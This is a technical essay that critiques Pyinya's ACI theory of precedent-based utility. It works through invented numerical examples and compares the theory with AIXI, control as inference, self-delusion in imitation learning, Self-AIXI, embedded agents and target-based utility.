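In the example, a uniform prior would give each future a base probability of one third. The probabilities among right futures would then be about 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, in the same order as the utilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Equal base probabilities are enough to make the most probable right future the one most likely to be right. But they don't make Theorem 1 useful, because all the continuations are tied for most probable and the base probabilities can't be used to identify the best one.

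Nearly equal base probabilities give a weaker guarantee. If no future is more than $r$ times as probable as another, the most probable right future has at least $1/r$ of the highest utility. To see why, let $w$ be the most probable right future and $v$ any other. Then $P(w)\,U(w)$ is at least $P(v)\,U(v)$, so $U(w)$ is at least $U(v)$ times $P(v)/P(w)$, and that ratio is at least $1/r$. In the example, $r$ is 3, so the utility must be at least 0.3, and it is in fact 0.5. Under a universal prior, $r$ may be huge. If a single program contributes nearly all of each future's probability, a 10-bit difference in program length makes $r$ about 1,000.

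Theorem 1 needs the most probable continuation, $w'$, to have the highest utility. By Bayes' theorem, this happens exactly when

$$\frac{P(w' \mid J=1)}{P(w')} \;\geq\; \frac{P(v \mid J=1)}{P(v)} \quad \text{for every other } v$$

Learning that a future is right multiplies its probability by some factor. This factor has to be at least as large for the most probable continuation as for any other future with nonzero probability. In the example, the factors are 1, 1.8 and 0.2, so the first future's probability stays the same and the second's nearly doubles.

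### What a rule produces and what it accepts

A rule can permit many futures that an agent following it would never choose. Suppose a driver's precedent fits three possible rules: never use toll roads (weight 0.4), never drive past schools (0.3) and never use motorways (0.3). There are four roads home, and the driver takes the fastest one that their rule allows. Road A is the fastest without a toll, road B is the fastest that avoids schools, and road C is the fastest that avoids motorways. Road D is a slow country lane.

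| Road | What it involves | Base probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A school and a motorway | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | A toll and a motorway | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | A toll and a school | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | None of these | Almost 0 | 1 |

Road D is right under all three rules, but hardly anyone takes it because each rule allows a faster road. An agent that does not know which rule is in force could be certain of being right by taking road D, but if it copies the most common choice, it takes road A, which is right only 40 per cent of the time.

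These utilities keep the weights of the rules fixed while the agent compares roads, as in the earlier repair with two rules. Pyinya's formula instead treats the road as evidence about which rule is in force. Taking road A then shows that the rule against tolls is in force, because no other rule would have led a driver to take it. All four roads get a utility of 1. This is correct for a driver who knew the rule and obeyed it, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose without knowing the rule.

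Some of Pyinya's other definitions also rely on what a rule would produce. The utility function in *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* compares policies. A policy determines what an agent would do after each history, but not which other actions would have been right.

In the post *ACI#8*, Pyinya proposes to estimate the value of a possible world from how likely it is that the same computer program outputs both that world and the examples of doing the right thing. If 0101010101 is such an example, a longer sequence of the same kind should have a high value. This works when a right future resembles the program's output. But none of the three kinds of driver would take road D, so an estimate based on programs that describe these drivers would give it a value close to zero, even though it is certain to be right.

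Sampling many possible futures and picking the best may not solve the problem either. If drivers take road D once in 1,000 trips, a sample of 100 trips has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. An agent that considers only sampled futures will usually not consider road D, however well it can judge futures.

### Conditions that are enough

Each of the following conditions guarantees that no continuation has a higher utility than the most probable one. The cases in the last column use invented numbers and keep the weights of the rules fixed.

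| Condition | Why it is enough | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of being right never falls as base probability rises | No less probable continuation can have a better chance | On a quiet road, 80 per cent of drivers speed and half of them are right; the other 20 per cent keep to the limit and are all right |
| Each rule accepts only the continuation it produces | The weight of the rules that accept $w$ is then $P(w)$, so utility equals base probability | At a green light, one rule (weight 0.7) produces going but also accepts waiting; the other (0.3) produces waiting and accepts nothing else. Going has a utility of 0.7 and waiting has 1 |
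| Every rule that still has weight accepts the most probable continuation | Its utility is 1, which no other can exceed | A driver who has always driven at 50 under signs for 50 meets a sign for 30 |
| All continuations have the same chance of being right | They all tie | A continuation with probability 0.6 has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and one with probability 0.4 has a 51 per cent chance |

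A counterexample to the claim must violate all four conditions, because any one of them makes the claim true. Under the second condition, Pyinya's problem becomes guessing again, because being right means matching the one continuation that the correct rule produces. Pyinya's ninth post has the same effect, because it defines the probability of being right as the probability of coming next. The fourth condition makes the claim true but useless for choosing, as happened when marks multiplied every probability by the same factor.

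The third condition is the most plausible one for an agent that follows precedent, and the repair with two rules satisfies it. The speed limit example shows how it can fail in a new situation. Suppose the precedent contains only signs for 50, so it fits both "never exceed 50" (weight 0.8) and "never exceed the posted limit" (weight 0.2) and cannot show which rule the judge uses. Suppose also that a driver always goes as fast as the rule allows. At a sign for 30, going at 50 has a base probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.8. Going at 30 has a base probability of only 0.2 but a utility of 1, because it complies with both rules.

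The third condition need not hold exactly. If the rules that reject the most probable continuation have a total weight of 1 per cent, that continuation has a utility of 0.99, and no other continuation can be better by more than 0.01. This may be close enough for a single step.

A long continuation is harder to guarantee because every step has to be right. Suppose the most probable continuation has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step. It then has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting all of the first 100 steps right. A less probable continuation with a 0.1 per cent chance of error per step would have about a 90 per cent chance. The gap between them grows from less than one percentage point at the first step to more than 50 points by the hundredth.

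## Does the most probable continuation tell an agent how to act?

An agent chooses one action at a time, and the environment responds after each one, so the agent cannot choose a whole continuation. Even if the agent knew which future was most likely to be right, it might have no reliable way to reach that future.

### Pursuing a goal and maximizing value

In an invented example, a driver has taken a mountain pass and the main road equally often. The pass is clear one time in ten. On the main road, the driver meets one of ten equally likely traffic patterns.

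| Future | Base probability | Utility | Probability that it happens and is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, clear | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Pass, blocked | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road, each of the ten patterns | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Pyinya defines a goal as the future with the highest utility, so the driver's goal is to cross the clear pass. A driver who pursues this goal sets out for the pass and usually finds it blocked. Pyinya's definition of value, which averages the utilities of all the futures a policy may lead to, gives

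$$V(\text{pass}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.09 \qquad V(\text{main road}) = 0.6$$

so the main road is more than six times as good.

The most probable continuation is to wait at the blocked pass, which is certain to be wrong. It ranks first only because the main road's probability is split among ten futures. Theorem 1 therefore fails in this example. Even where the theorem holds, it identifies a future rather than the road the driver should take.

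A continuation also contains only one observation at each step. The plan "take the pass, find it clear, cross it" doesn't include what the driver should do if the pass is blocked. The driver could work out a new continuation at the pass, but would by then be a long way from the main road.

### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI chooses actions by value. In Hutter's notation the agent acts first in each step, with action $y_k$, and then receives a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r(x_k)$. If $m$ is the last step, the agent's next action is

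$$\arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{y_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{y_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[r(x_k) + \cdots + r(x_m)\big]\; \xi(x_{k:m} \mid h_{<k},\, y_{k:m})$$

Here $\xi$ is a universal prior over environments, and the last factor is the probability of the future percepts given the history and the future actions. The agent adds up the rewards in each possible future and weights the total by the probability of that future's percepts. It then works backwards from the last step, averaging over the possible percepts at each of the environment's moves and choosing the best action at each of its own.

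The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. Suppose a sign at a junction points left or right with equal probability, and only the turn it indicates is open. A driver who reads the sign before choosing always gets through, while one who chooses in advance gets through half the time.

The rule also includes rewards after the next one. In Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent gets a reward only when it wins a game. If it maximized only the next reward, it would play very badly, because almost no single move brings one. By contrast, a sequence predictor can consider one symbol at a time, because its guesses don't change what follows.

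A universal prior over whole histories, as in Pyinya's theorem, multiplies the probability of each observation by the probability of each action, so a future can rank highly because the agent usually acts that way. Habit has no such effect in AIXI's rule, which conditions on the agent's actions instead of assigning them probabilities. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as extending optimal passive induction to active agents, but leaves open whether the optimality theorems also extend to active agents.

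Pyinya's utility would fit this rule. If the only reward is a 1, given at the end if the predicted future was right, then the expected reward is the probability of being right, and the driver takes the main road. Such an agent would not need Theorem 1.

### Planning as inference

Machine learning researchers have another way to get decisions from probabilities, called planning as inference or control as inference, which also adds a binary variable to the sequence. The standard account is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), which *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes as the clearest statement of the approach.

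Levine attaches a variable $O_t$ to each step, with the value 1 if the step is optimal and 0 if it is not. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the probability of a 1 depends on the reward:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{\,r(s_t, a_t)}$$

This is a probability only if rewards are zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −2 gives it a probability of about 0.14. The variable resembles Pyinya's mark, but its probability comes from a reward someone supplied, whereas the mark's probability has to come from the precedent.

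The agent then supposes that every $O_t$ is 1 and asks what it probably did. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) is

$$P(\tau \mid \text{every } O_t = 1) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\; e^{\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T}$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, and all actions are equally probable beforehand, $P(\tau)$ is the same for every possible trajectory. After conditioning on success, the most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest total reward. This is a second clear case, besides scoring correct guesses, in which the most probable continuation is the best one, but it depends on all three conditions.

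The second of these requirements is a problem for a universal prior, which gives habitual actions more probability than unusual ones. Levine points out that one can absorb unequal probabilities into the reward by adding the logarithm of each action's probability. An action ten times as probable as another would then get an extra reward of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so the agent would value doing what it usually does for its own sake.

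### Why supposing success makes an agent optimistic

Chance causes a different error. In an invented example, a driver can stay behind a lorry, for a certain reward of −2, or overtake on a blind bend. Overtaking has a reward of 0 if the road is clear, with probability 0.2, and −10 if it is not. The expected rewards are −2 for staying and −8 for overtaking. But the probabilities of success are

$$e^{-2} \approx 0.135 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\,e^{0} + 0.8\,e^{-10} \approx 0.200$$

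Overtaking comes out ahead, and an agent that draws its action from the distribution given success overtakes about 60 per cent of the time.

The exponential makes a reward of −20 hardly worse than one of −10, because success is almost impossible in both cases, so the average depends mostly on the good outcome. Conditioning on success also changes how likely the outcomes appear. The road was clear in 99.98 per cent of the cases in which overtaking succeeds. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it has some control over outcomes as well as its own actions, which can lead to disastrous policies.

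The standard correction is to let only the policy change. The agent looks for the distribution closest to the one given success, but considers only distributions in which the outcomes of each action keep their true probabilities. Levine shows that this amounts to maximizing expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. An action is now worth its reward plus the ordinary average of what follows, so staying is worth −2 and overtaking −8. The agent still draws its action at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-8}$, so it stays behind the lorry 99.75 per cent of the time. Multiplying all rewards by a large enough number brings it arbitrarily close to always taking the best action.

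Pyinya's utility avoids part of the problem because it is already a probability and needs no exponential. The chance of being right is 0.09 after taking the pass and 0.6 after taking the main road, and these are the values of the two choices. But the agent is again too optimistic if it looks for the single most probable future in which it is right. In the table, that future is the clear pass, with probability 0.045, since no pattern of traffic on the main road has more than 0.03. The agent would take the pass because it had assumed that the pass was clear.

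Levine's correction assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are known. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* presents K-learning, a modification of the framework for agents that have to learn these probabilities.

### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

When an agent learns from a record of an expert's actions, the expert may have known things that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem this causes with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where it is, the expert opens that box, and the record contains only the choice and what was inside.

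A predictor trained on such records works well while it watches the expert. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty. When the predictor chooses for itself, it again gives each box 1/2, so it picks one at random. If it treats this pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked, even though the correct probability is still 1/2.

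Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the location of the prize determined the choice. The agent's choice was random. The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which leaves beliefs about anything that came before the action unchanged. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $o$ is what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are

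$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken this action. The agent can still learn from the results of its action.

More experience does not necessarily cure the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. From these numbers we can calculate what a single try does to the odds that the chosen machine is the best one, compared with any one of the others:

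| Result of the try | Own choice counts as evidence | Own choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | Odds rise 18-fold | Odds rise 3-fold |
| Pays nothing | Odds double | Odds fall to a third |

An agent that treats its own choices as evidence becomes more confident in a machine by choosing it, even when the machine pays nothing. In one of the paper's three printed runs of such an agent, it settled on a bad machine almost at once and played it in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it was paid only five times. In another, it mostly played a different bad machine. In all three runs where the agent treated its choices as interventions instead, it ended up playing mainly the best machine.

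The agent in these runs draws its action from the model's probabilities for the expert's next move, rather than picking the most probable action, and treats its earlier draws as interventions. This amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The first version of ACI also drew its actions at random from what it had learned about policies, but it did not distinguish the precedent's actions from its own.

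Whether Pyinya's agent has this problem depends on where the precedent came from. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion doesn't arise if no hidden factor influenced the actions, and that it matters little if the observations reveal almost everything the expert knew. An agent that continues its own record, with the same information as before, may therefore be safe. Pyinya's human-controlled robot is a harder case, because its operator might have checked customers' credit on a screen the robot's cameras didn't record. The record would then show sales only to customers with good credit, and an agent trained on it could take its own decision to sell as proof that a customer will pay.

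An agent can't work out how to act from the expert's record alone, without knowing what caused what. Ortega and colleagues also describe boxes for which the order of events is reversed, so that opening a box puts the prize in it. An agent that picks at random then gets the prize every time. The expert's record is the same in both worlds, an opened box followed by a prize. Since $M$ depends only on the sequence, it gives the same predictions for both, however long the precedent is.

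The marks don't help here, because every box in the record has a mark of 1. Ortega and colleagues warn against choosing a desired result, conditioning on it and then acting on the model's predictions, because choosing a result is itself an action and is not evidence about hidden facts. An agent that conditions on all its future marks being 1 does this. The solution Ortega and colleagues propose requires an expert during training who can say, after each of the agent's actions, what they would have done instead. They regard learning from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem.

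### An imitator that asks for help

Always doing what someone would most probably do is different from imitating them. If a good driver checks the mirror with probability 0.4 at each step, an agent that always picks the driver's most probable action never checks it. The most probable continuation of 20 steps also contains no check, yet the real driver would go 20 steps without checking with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000.

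*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that samples its actions and sometimes lets the demonstrator choose instead. It starts with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. The list can contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, weighted by program length as in a universal prior. The imitator updates these weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action, so its own actions never count as evidence about the demonstrator's policy.

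At each step, the imitator considers only policies whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of themselves and all the policies ranked above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. Suppose two policies qualify. One stops with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, and the other stops with probability 0.6 and goes with probability 0.4. The imitator then stops with probability 0.6, goes with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3.

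Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer with time. If $w$ is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\leq\; |\mathcal{A}|\;\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. They also prove that the true policy stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, and that, if it does, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. A further theorem concerns disasters. If the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

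These bounds are very loose. With four actions, $w$ at one in a thousand and $\alpha$ at one in 100,000, the sum can reach about $10^{20}$, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for longer than anyone could wait. It asked far less often in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the person it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, in which the clients wanted roughly 12,300 recommendations, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

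The proofs assume that the true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Cohen and colleagues also give no general way to choose $\alpha$, which must be well below an unknown prior weight. But for an agent that follows precedent, the design has an advantage over both the most probable continuation and ordinary sampling, because the agent can find out which rule applies when the precedent fits several that disagree about a new situation.

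### An agent that predicts itself

An agent can also predict its own behaviour without imitating it. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI, which has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, $\xi$, and another about its own policy, $\zeta$. It chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$ is the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. AIXI has to search through all its possible future actions for the best ones. Self-AIXI uses a forecast of what it will do and optimizes only the next step.

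Self-AIXI takes the action it values most, even if it expected to take another. If it expects to take action A with probability 0.9, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6, it takes B. It then expects B a little more in similar situations, so its forecasts come to include the improvement. Its actions are evidence only about its own policy, because its mixture over environments takes actions as inputs instead of predicting them, as AIXI's does. Self-AIXI therefore avoids the mistake with the two boxes.

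Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. The proof requires the list of possible policies to include Self-AIXI itself. It also requires a condition that they conjecture but do not prove, which is roughly that one badly chosen action must not leave the agent much further from the best achievable value than its own choice would have. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

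*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions in this proof unjustified, crediting the objection to Wyeth, and offers a different version. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks one at random. With four actions and $\tau = 0.04$, the best action has a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The paper states that, without the disputed assumptions, this agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects the subject to planning as inference by rewriting the objectives of AIXI and Self-AIXI as likelihoods. It adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to gather correct data about the world.

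### When an action really is evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that are closer to Pyinya's, because they use a single prior for percepts and actions together. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so learning about its own actions can change the agent's beliefs about everything else. Ortega and colleagues warn against this, but Meulemans and colleagues defend it for worlds that contain similar agents.

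Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. In a version with invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an action, recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Since the copies choose alike, cooperating indicates a payoff of 3 and defecting indicates a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates.

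Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior leads to this kind of reasoning without any special assumption. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because a program can use the same code twice. Under the prior, an agent's behaviour is therefore informative about how others behave from the start.

This case differs from the two boxes because the link in the record still holds when the agent chooses. The expert's choice matched the prize because someone had told the expert where it was. Nobody tells the agent, so the prediction that the agent's box contains the prize is wrong half the time. The two copies match because they run the same program, and they are still running it when they decide. A defender of causal decision theory would still object that cooperating does not cause the other copy to cooperate, but the prediction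 that the copies will match is correct.

Even these agents combine their predictions with planning, or with a learned policy that improves on the predictions, rather than simply carrying out their most probable action. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge approximately to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour is related to that of others. The proof requires each agent to give some prior probability to the universe it is in.

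This requirement, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet when the universe contains agents as complex as the predictor. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the same device to Self-AIXI and notes that one definition of an action's value would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist", so an agent that predicts itself need not reason evidentially.

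### Deriving the line between agent and environment

All these theories start with a sequence already divided into observations and actions. In *ACI#6*, Pyinya argues that this division should come from something more basic, because a real agent is part of the world and has no fixed channels for input and output.

Pyinya defines memory and "prophecy" using mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. An object's memory of something is the mutual information between the object's present state and that thing's past state. Its prophecy uses that thing's future state instead. If a driver's present state determines which of four equally likely exits the car will take, the driver has two bits of prophecy about the car. An object with a lot of prophecy about its own future is autonomous, and Pyinya counts it as an individual.

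The boundary appears as an individual learns the rules of its world. It finds that its body has never been hotter than 1,000 kelvin, although other things have, and concludes that a special rule protects it. Pyinya suggests that such rules are what people call goals or emotions. They come from survivorship bias, because an individual that had reached 1,000 kelvin would not have survived to remember it. A precedent contains no 0s for a similar reason.

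Prophecy covers both predicting a future state and bringing it about, and Pyinya sees no general need to prefer one interpretation. But the example of the two boxes shows why an agent needs the distinction. The expert's choice and the position of the prize share one bit of mutual information whether the prize was there first or the choice put it there. Mutual information therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases, even though an agent that opens a box at random will find the prize half the time in the first and every time in the second.

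## Should the probability of being judged right count as utility?

If Pyinya's proof were sound, it would show that the most probable continuation is the one most likely to be judged right. For it to also show that this continuation is the best choice, the probability of being judged right would have to be a good measure of utility. The numerical examples below are invented, and the objections are original unless credited to someone.

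### The four axioms

*ACI #3* claims that this utility obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which is correct as long as the precedent stays the same. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. In the mountain pass example, crossing the clear pass had a utility of 0.9, taking the main road 0.6 and waiting at the blocked pass 0. A lottery's score is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

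Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, which it can because each has a single score. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which is true of any scores. Continuity means that some mixture of the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Here, a 2/3 chance of the clear pass and a 1/3 chance of the blocked one score 0.6, the same as the main road. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If the third lottery makes up half of each mixture, the difference between the mixtures' scores is half the difference between A and B, with the same sign.

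*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, which treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. This holds if the agent's record leaves out the random steps, but a continuation contains everything the agent observes, including coin tosses. Suppose two patients need the last hospital bed, and the judge approves of tossing a coin but not of simply picking someone. Giving the bed to the first patient is then right only if there was a toss. The agent can still obey the axioms by treating giving the bed with a toss and giving it without one as different outcomes, but the axioms then rule out very little.

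The axioms also allow many other utilities. An agent that squared every probability of being right would still obey them and would rank individual continuations in the same order, but it would rank some lotteries differently. Without squaring, a continuation with a 0.6 probability of being right beats an even chance of getting one with 0.9 or one with 0.2, which averages 0.55. Squaring reverses the preference, because the scores become 0.36 and 0.425. But a lottery's overall probability of being right is the average of that probability over its continuations, so an agent that cares only about being right has to use the probability itself.

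The same fact links the definition to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, as a commenter on *ACI#8* suggested. Jeffrey gave every proposition a desirability, including ones such as "I take the pass". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of being right averages in the same way. Pyinya welcomed the comparison but replied that Jeffrey starts from given preferences, whereas in ACI they are supposed to come from examples.

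Under a universal prior, the probabilities of the continuations may add up to less than 1. Adding the same number to every utility can then change which policy is preferred, although it should not. Suppose one policy is certain to lead to a continuation with a utility of 0.5. Another has an 80 per cent chance of leading to one with a utility of 0.7, and the rest of its probability is missing. The policies score 0.5 and 0.56. Adding 1 to both utilities changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.36, which reverses the order. Wyeth and Hutter show that adding events to the space of outcomes, and giving them utilities as well, can restore von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality. If stopping is an outcome with a utility of 0, adding 1 raises that utility too, so the second policy scores 1.56 and stays ahead.

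### What a new precedent changes

All this holds for one precedent at a time. *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* calls the change from one precedent to the next a "fluctuation" and compares the agent to a river that nobody can step into twice.

Suppose a driver's precedent fits two rules, "keep to the speed limit" (weight 0.6) and "keep up with the traffic" (weight 0.4). On a road where everyone is speeding, keeping to the limit has a utility of 0.6 and keeping up has 0.4. A new record arrives that is 3.5 times as probable under the traffic rule as under the speed-limit rule. The odds change from 6:4 to 6:14, so the utilities become 0.3 and 0.7, and the driver now prefers to keep up with the traffic.

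This reversal is not irrational if there is a fixed fact about which rule is correct. The full outcome is then a continuation together with its verdict, and its utility is always 1 or 0. The record changes only what the driver knows about the verdict. Before the record arrives, the driver cannot foresee which way the utilities will move. If the utility of keeping to the limit could become either 0.3 or 0.9, the two must be equally likely, because they have to average 0.6. The driver should wait for the record if possible, because choosing afterwards gives a 0.7 chance of being right in one case and 0.9 in the other, or 0.8 on average.

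A change that the agent can foresee is a more serious problem. In *ACI#5: From Human-AI Co-evolution to the Evolution of Value Systems*, Pyinya proposes giving older precedents less weight than newer ones, so that an agent slowly forgets old values. Suppose the two rules start equal, old precedents favour the speed limit by 9 to 1, and recent ones favour the traffic rule by 4 to 1. Together, they put the speed limit ahead by 9 to 4. If the old evidence counts half as much next year, its odds fall to 3 to 1 (the square root of 9), and the traffic rule leads by 4 to 3.

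The driver knows this today, although no new information is coming. If the choice concerns a trip two years from now, someone could charge the driver a small fee today to change the plan from keeping up to keeping to the limit, and another fee next year to change it back. The driver would lose both fees for certain and end up with the original plan.

Pyinya has a good reason for forgetting, since agents and their environments change. But a driver who took these changes into account would estimate today what will count as right in two years. Today's utilities would already include the expected change, and the fees would no longer tempt the driver.

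The agent's own actions can also distort the function. In the failed version, an agent can use the utility function to tell whether a new action is right, since waiting for evolution would be too slow. Suppose the driver keeps to the limit and then adds this to the precedent as a right action. The traffic rule no longer fits the precedent, so the weight of the limit rule rises from 0.6 to 1, even though nobody has judged the driving. The formal definition in *ACI #3* avoids this by keeping unjudged actions separate from the precedent.

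Pyinya also uses uncertainty about later utilities to explain why people discount the future. In *ACI#8*, the value of a distant reward is less certain because many different histories could lead to it, but it is not inherently lower. A high value can mostly only fall, which looks like discounting. Something with little value today could become more valuable. Pyinya's example is helium, which nuclear fusion might make more or less valuable.

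### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Decision theorists had treated utility as a probability long before Pyinya. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that one can read the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. The other lottery is an uncertain target $T$, and the utility of an outcome $x$ is the probability that $x$ is at least as good as the target:

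$$U(x) = P(x \succeq T)$$

For example, suppose a traveller needs to pay a fare that is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 100 dollars. Having 10 dollars is enough in one case out of three, 20 in two, and 100 in all three, so the utilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A certain 20 dollars is better than an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, which pays the fare only half the time. The usual explanation would be that the traveller dislikes risk, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. If the fare is treated as a target, the explanation is that the traveller prefers the 20 dollars because the fare is probably low.

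In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi extended this result to Leonard Savage's axioms, which cover choices where the agent must supply its own probabilities. They proved that nobody can tell whether an agent obeying these axioms is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

So writing utility as a probability is legitimate. But this only weakly supports Pyinya's definition, because the translation works for other goals too. If an agent wants only paperclips, up to some maximum number, one could rescale its utility function and read it as the probability of meeting a paperclip target. The theory doesn't make being judged right a better target than that.

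The translation also requires the target to be independent of what the agent does. Pyinya's formula breaks this condition by treating the continuation as evidence about the rule. Under the formula, the target matches whichever road home the agent chooses, so all four got a utility of 1.

Even when the target is independent, an agent that knows only its utilities can't tell how much it would gain by asking its judge a question. Suppose again that keeping to the limit has a utility of 0.6 and keeping up with the traffic has 0.4. With the two rules, exactly one of these is right. But a target could produce the same utilities if both options met it with probability 0.4, only keeping to the limit met it with probability 0.2, and neither did with probability 0.4. The driver would rank all lotteries the same way in both cases. Asking which standard applied before choosing would raise the driver's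 chance of success to 1 with the two rules, but would leave it at 0.6 with the target, because there keeping to the limit is never the worse option.

*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds another limit, which is that the translation does not always work for several attributes. It does work for a single attribute such as money, provided that utility is bounded and never falls as the amount rises. Suppose a driver can find the way with a phone or a paper map. Having neither has a utility of 0, having one has 0.8 and having both has 1. If there were a target for each item and the driver had to meet both targets, a phone alone would be enough in 80 per cent of cases, and so would a map alone. Either one alone would therefore be enough in at least 60 per cent of cases, and in those cases the driver would need neither. Having neither would then have a utility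 of at least 0.6 rather than 0.

Pyinya's judge avoids this problem by judging each continuation as a whole. The problem would return if someone built the judge from separate tests, such as one for safety and one for speed, and required the agent to pass all of them.

### Why an upper limit helps

A utility that never exceeds 1 has an advantage under a universal prior. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, under this kind of prior, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded.

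A rough argument shows why. Suppose utility has no upper limit. For any number $n$, a program can search through possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least $2^n$, then produce it. Such a program needs only a fixed set of instructions and a description of $n$, which takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Its weight is therefore at least about $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor, and it contributes at least

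$$\frac{2^n}{n^2}$$

to the expected utility, up to the same factor. This is about 10 for $n = 10$, 2,600 for $n = 20$ and 1.2 million for $n = 30$. The contributions keep growing, so their sum is infinite. If utilities can also be negative without limit, the sum has no definite value at all. Either way, the agent can't use expected utility to compare two actions. Experience does not help, because a program can reproduce the agent's history first and then do the same thing, at the cost of a fixed number of extra bits.

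The probability of being judged right avoids this problem, as would any other bounded utility. But Pyinya's definition is stricter than a bound alone, because the judgement function has only two values.

### Degrees of right and wrong

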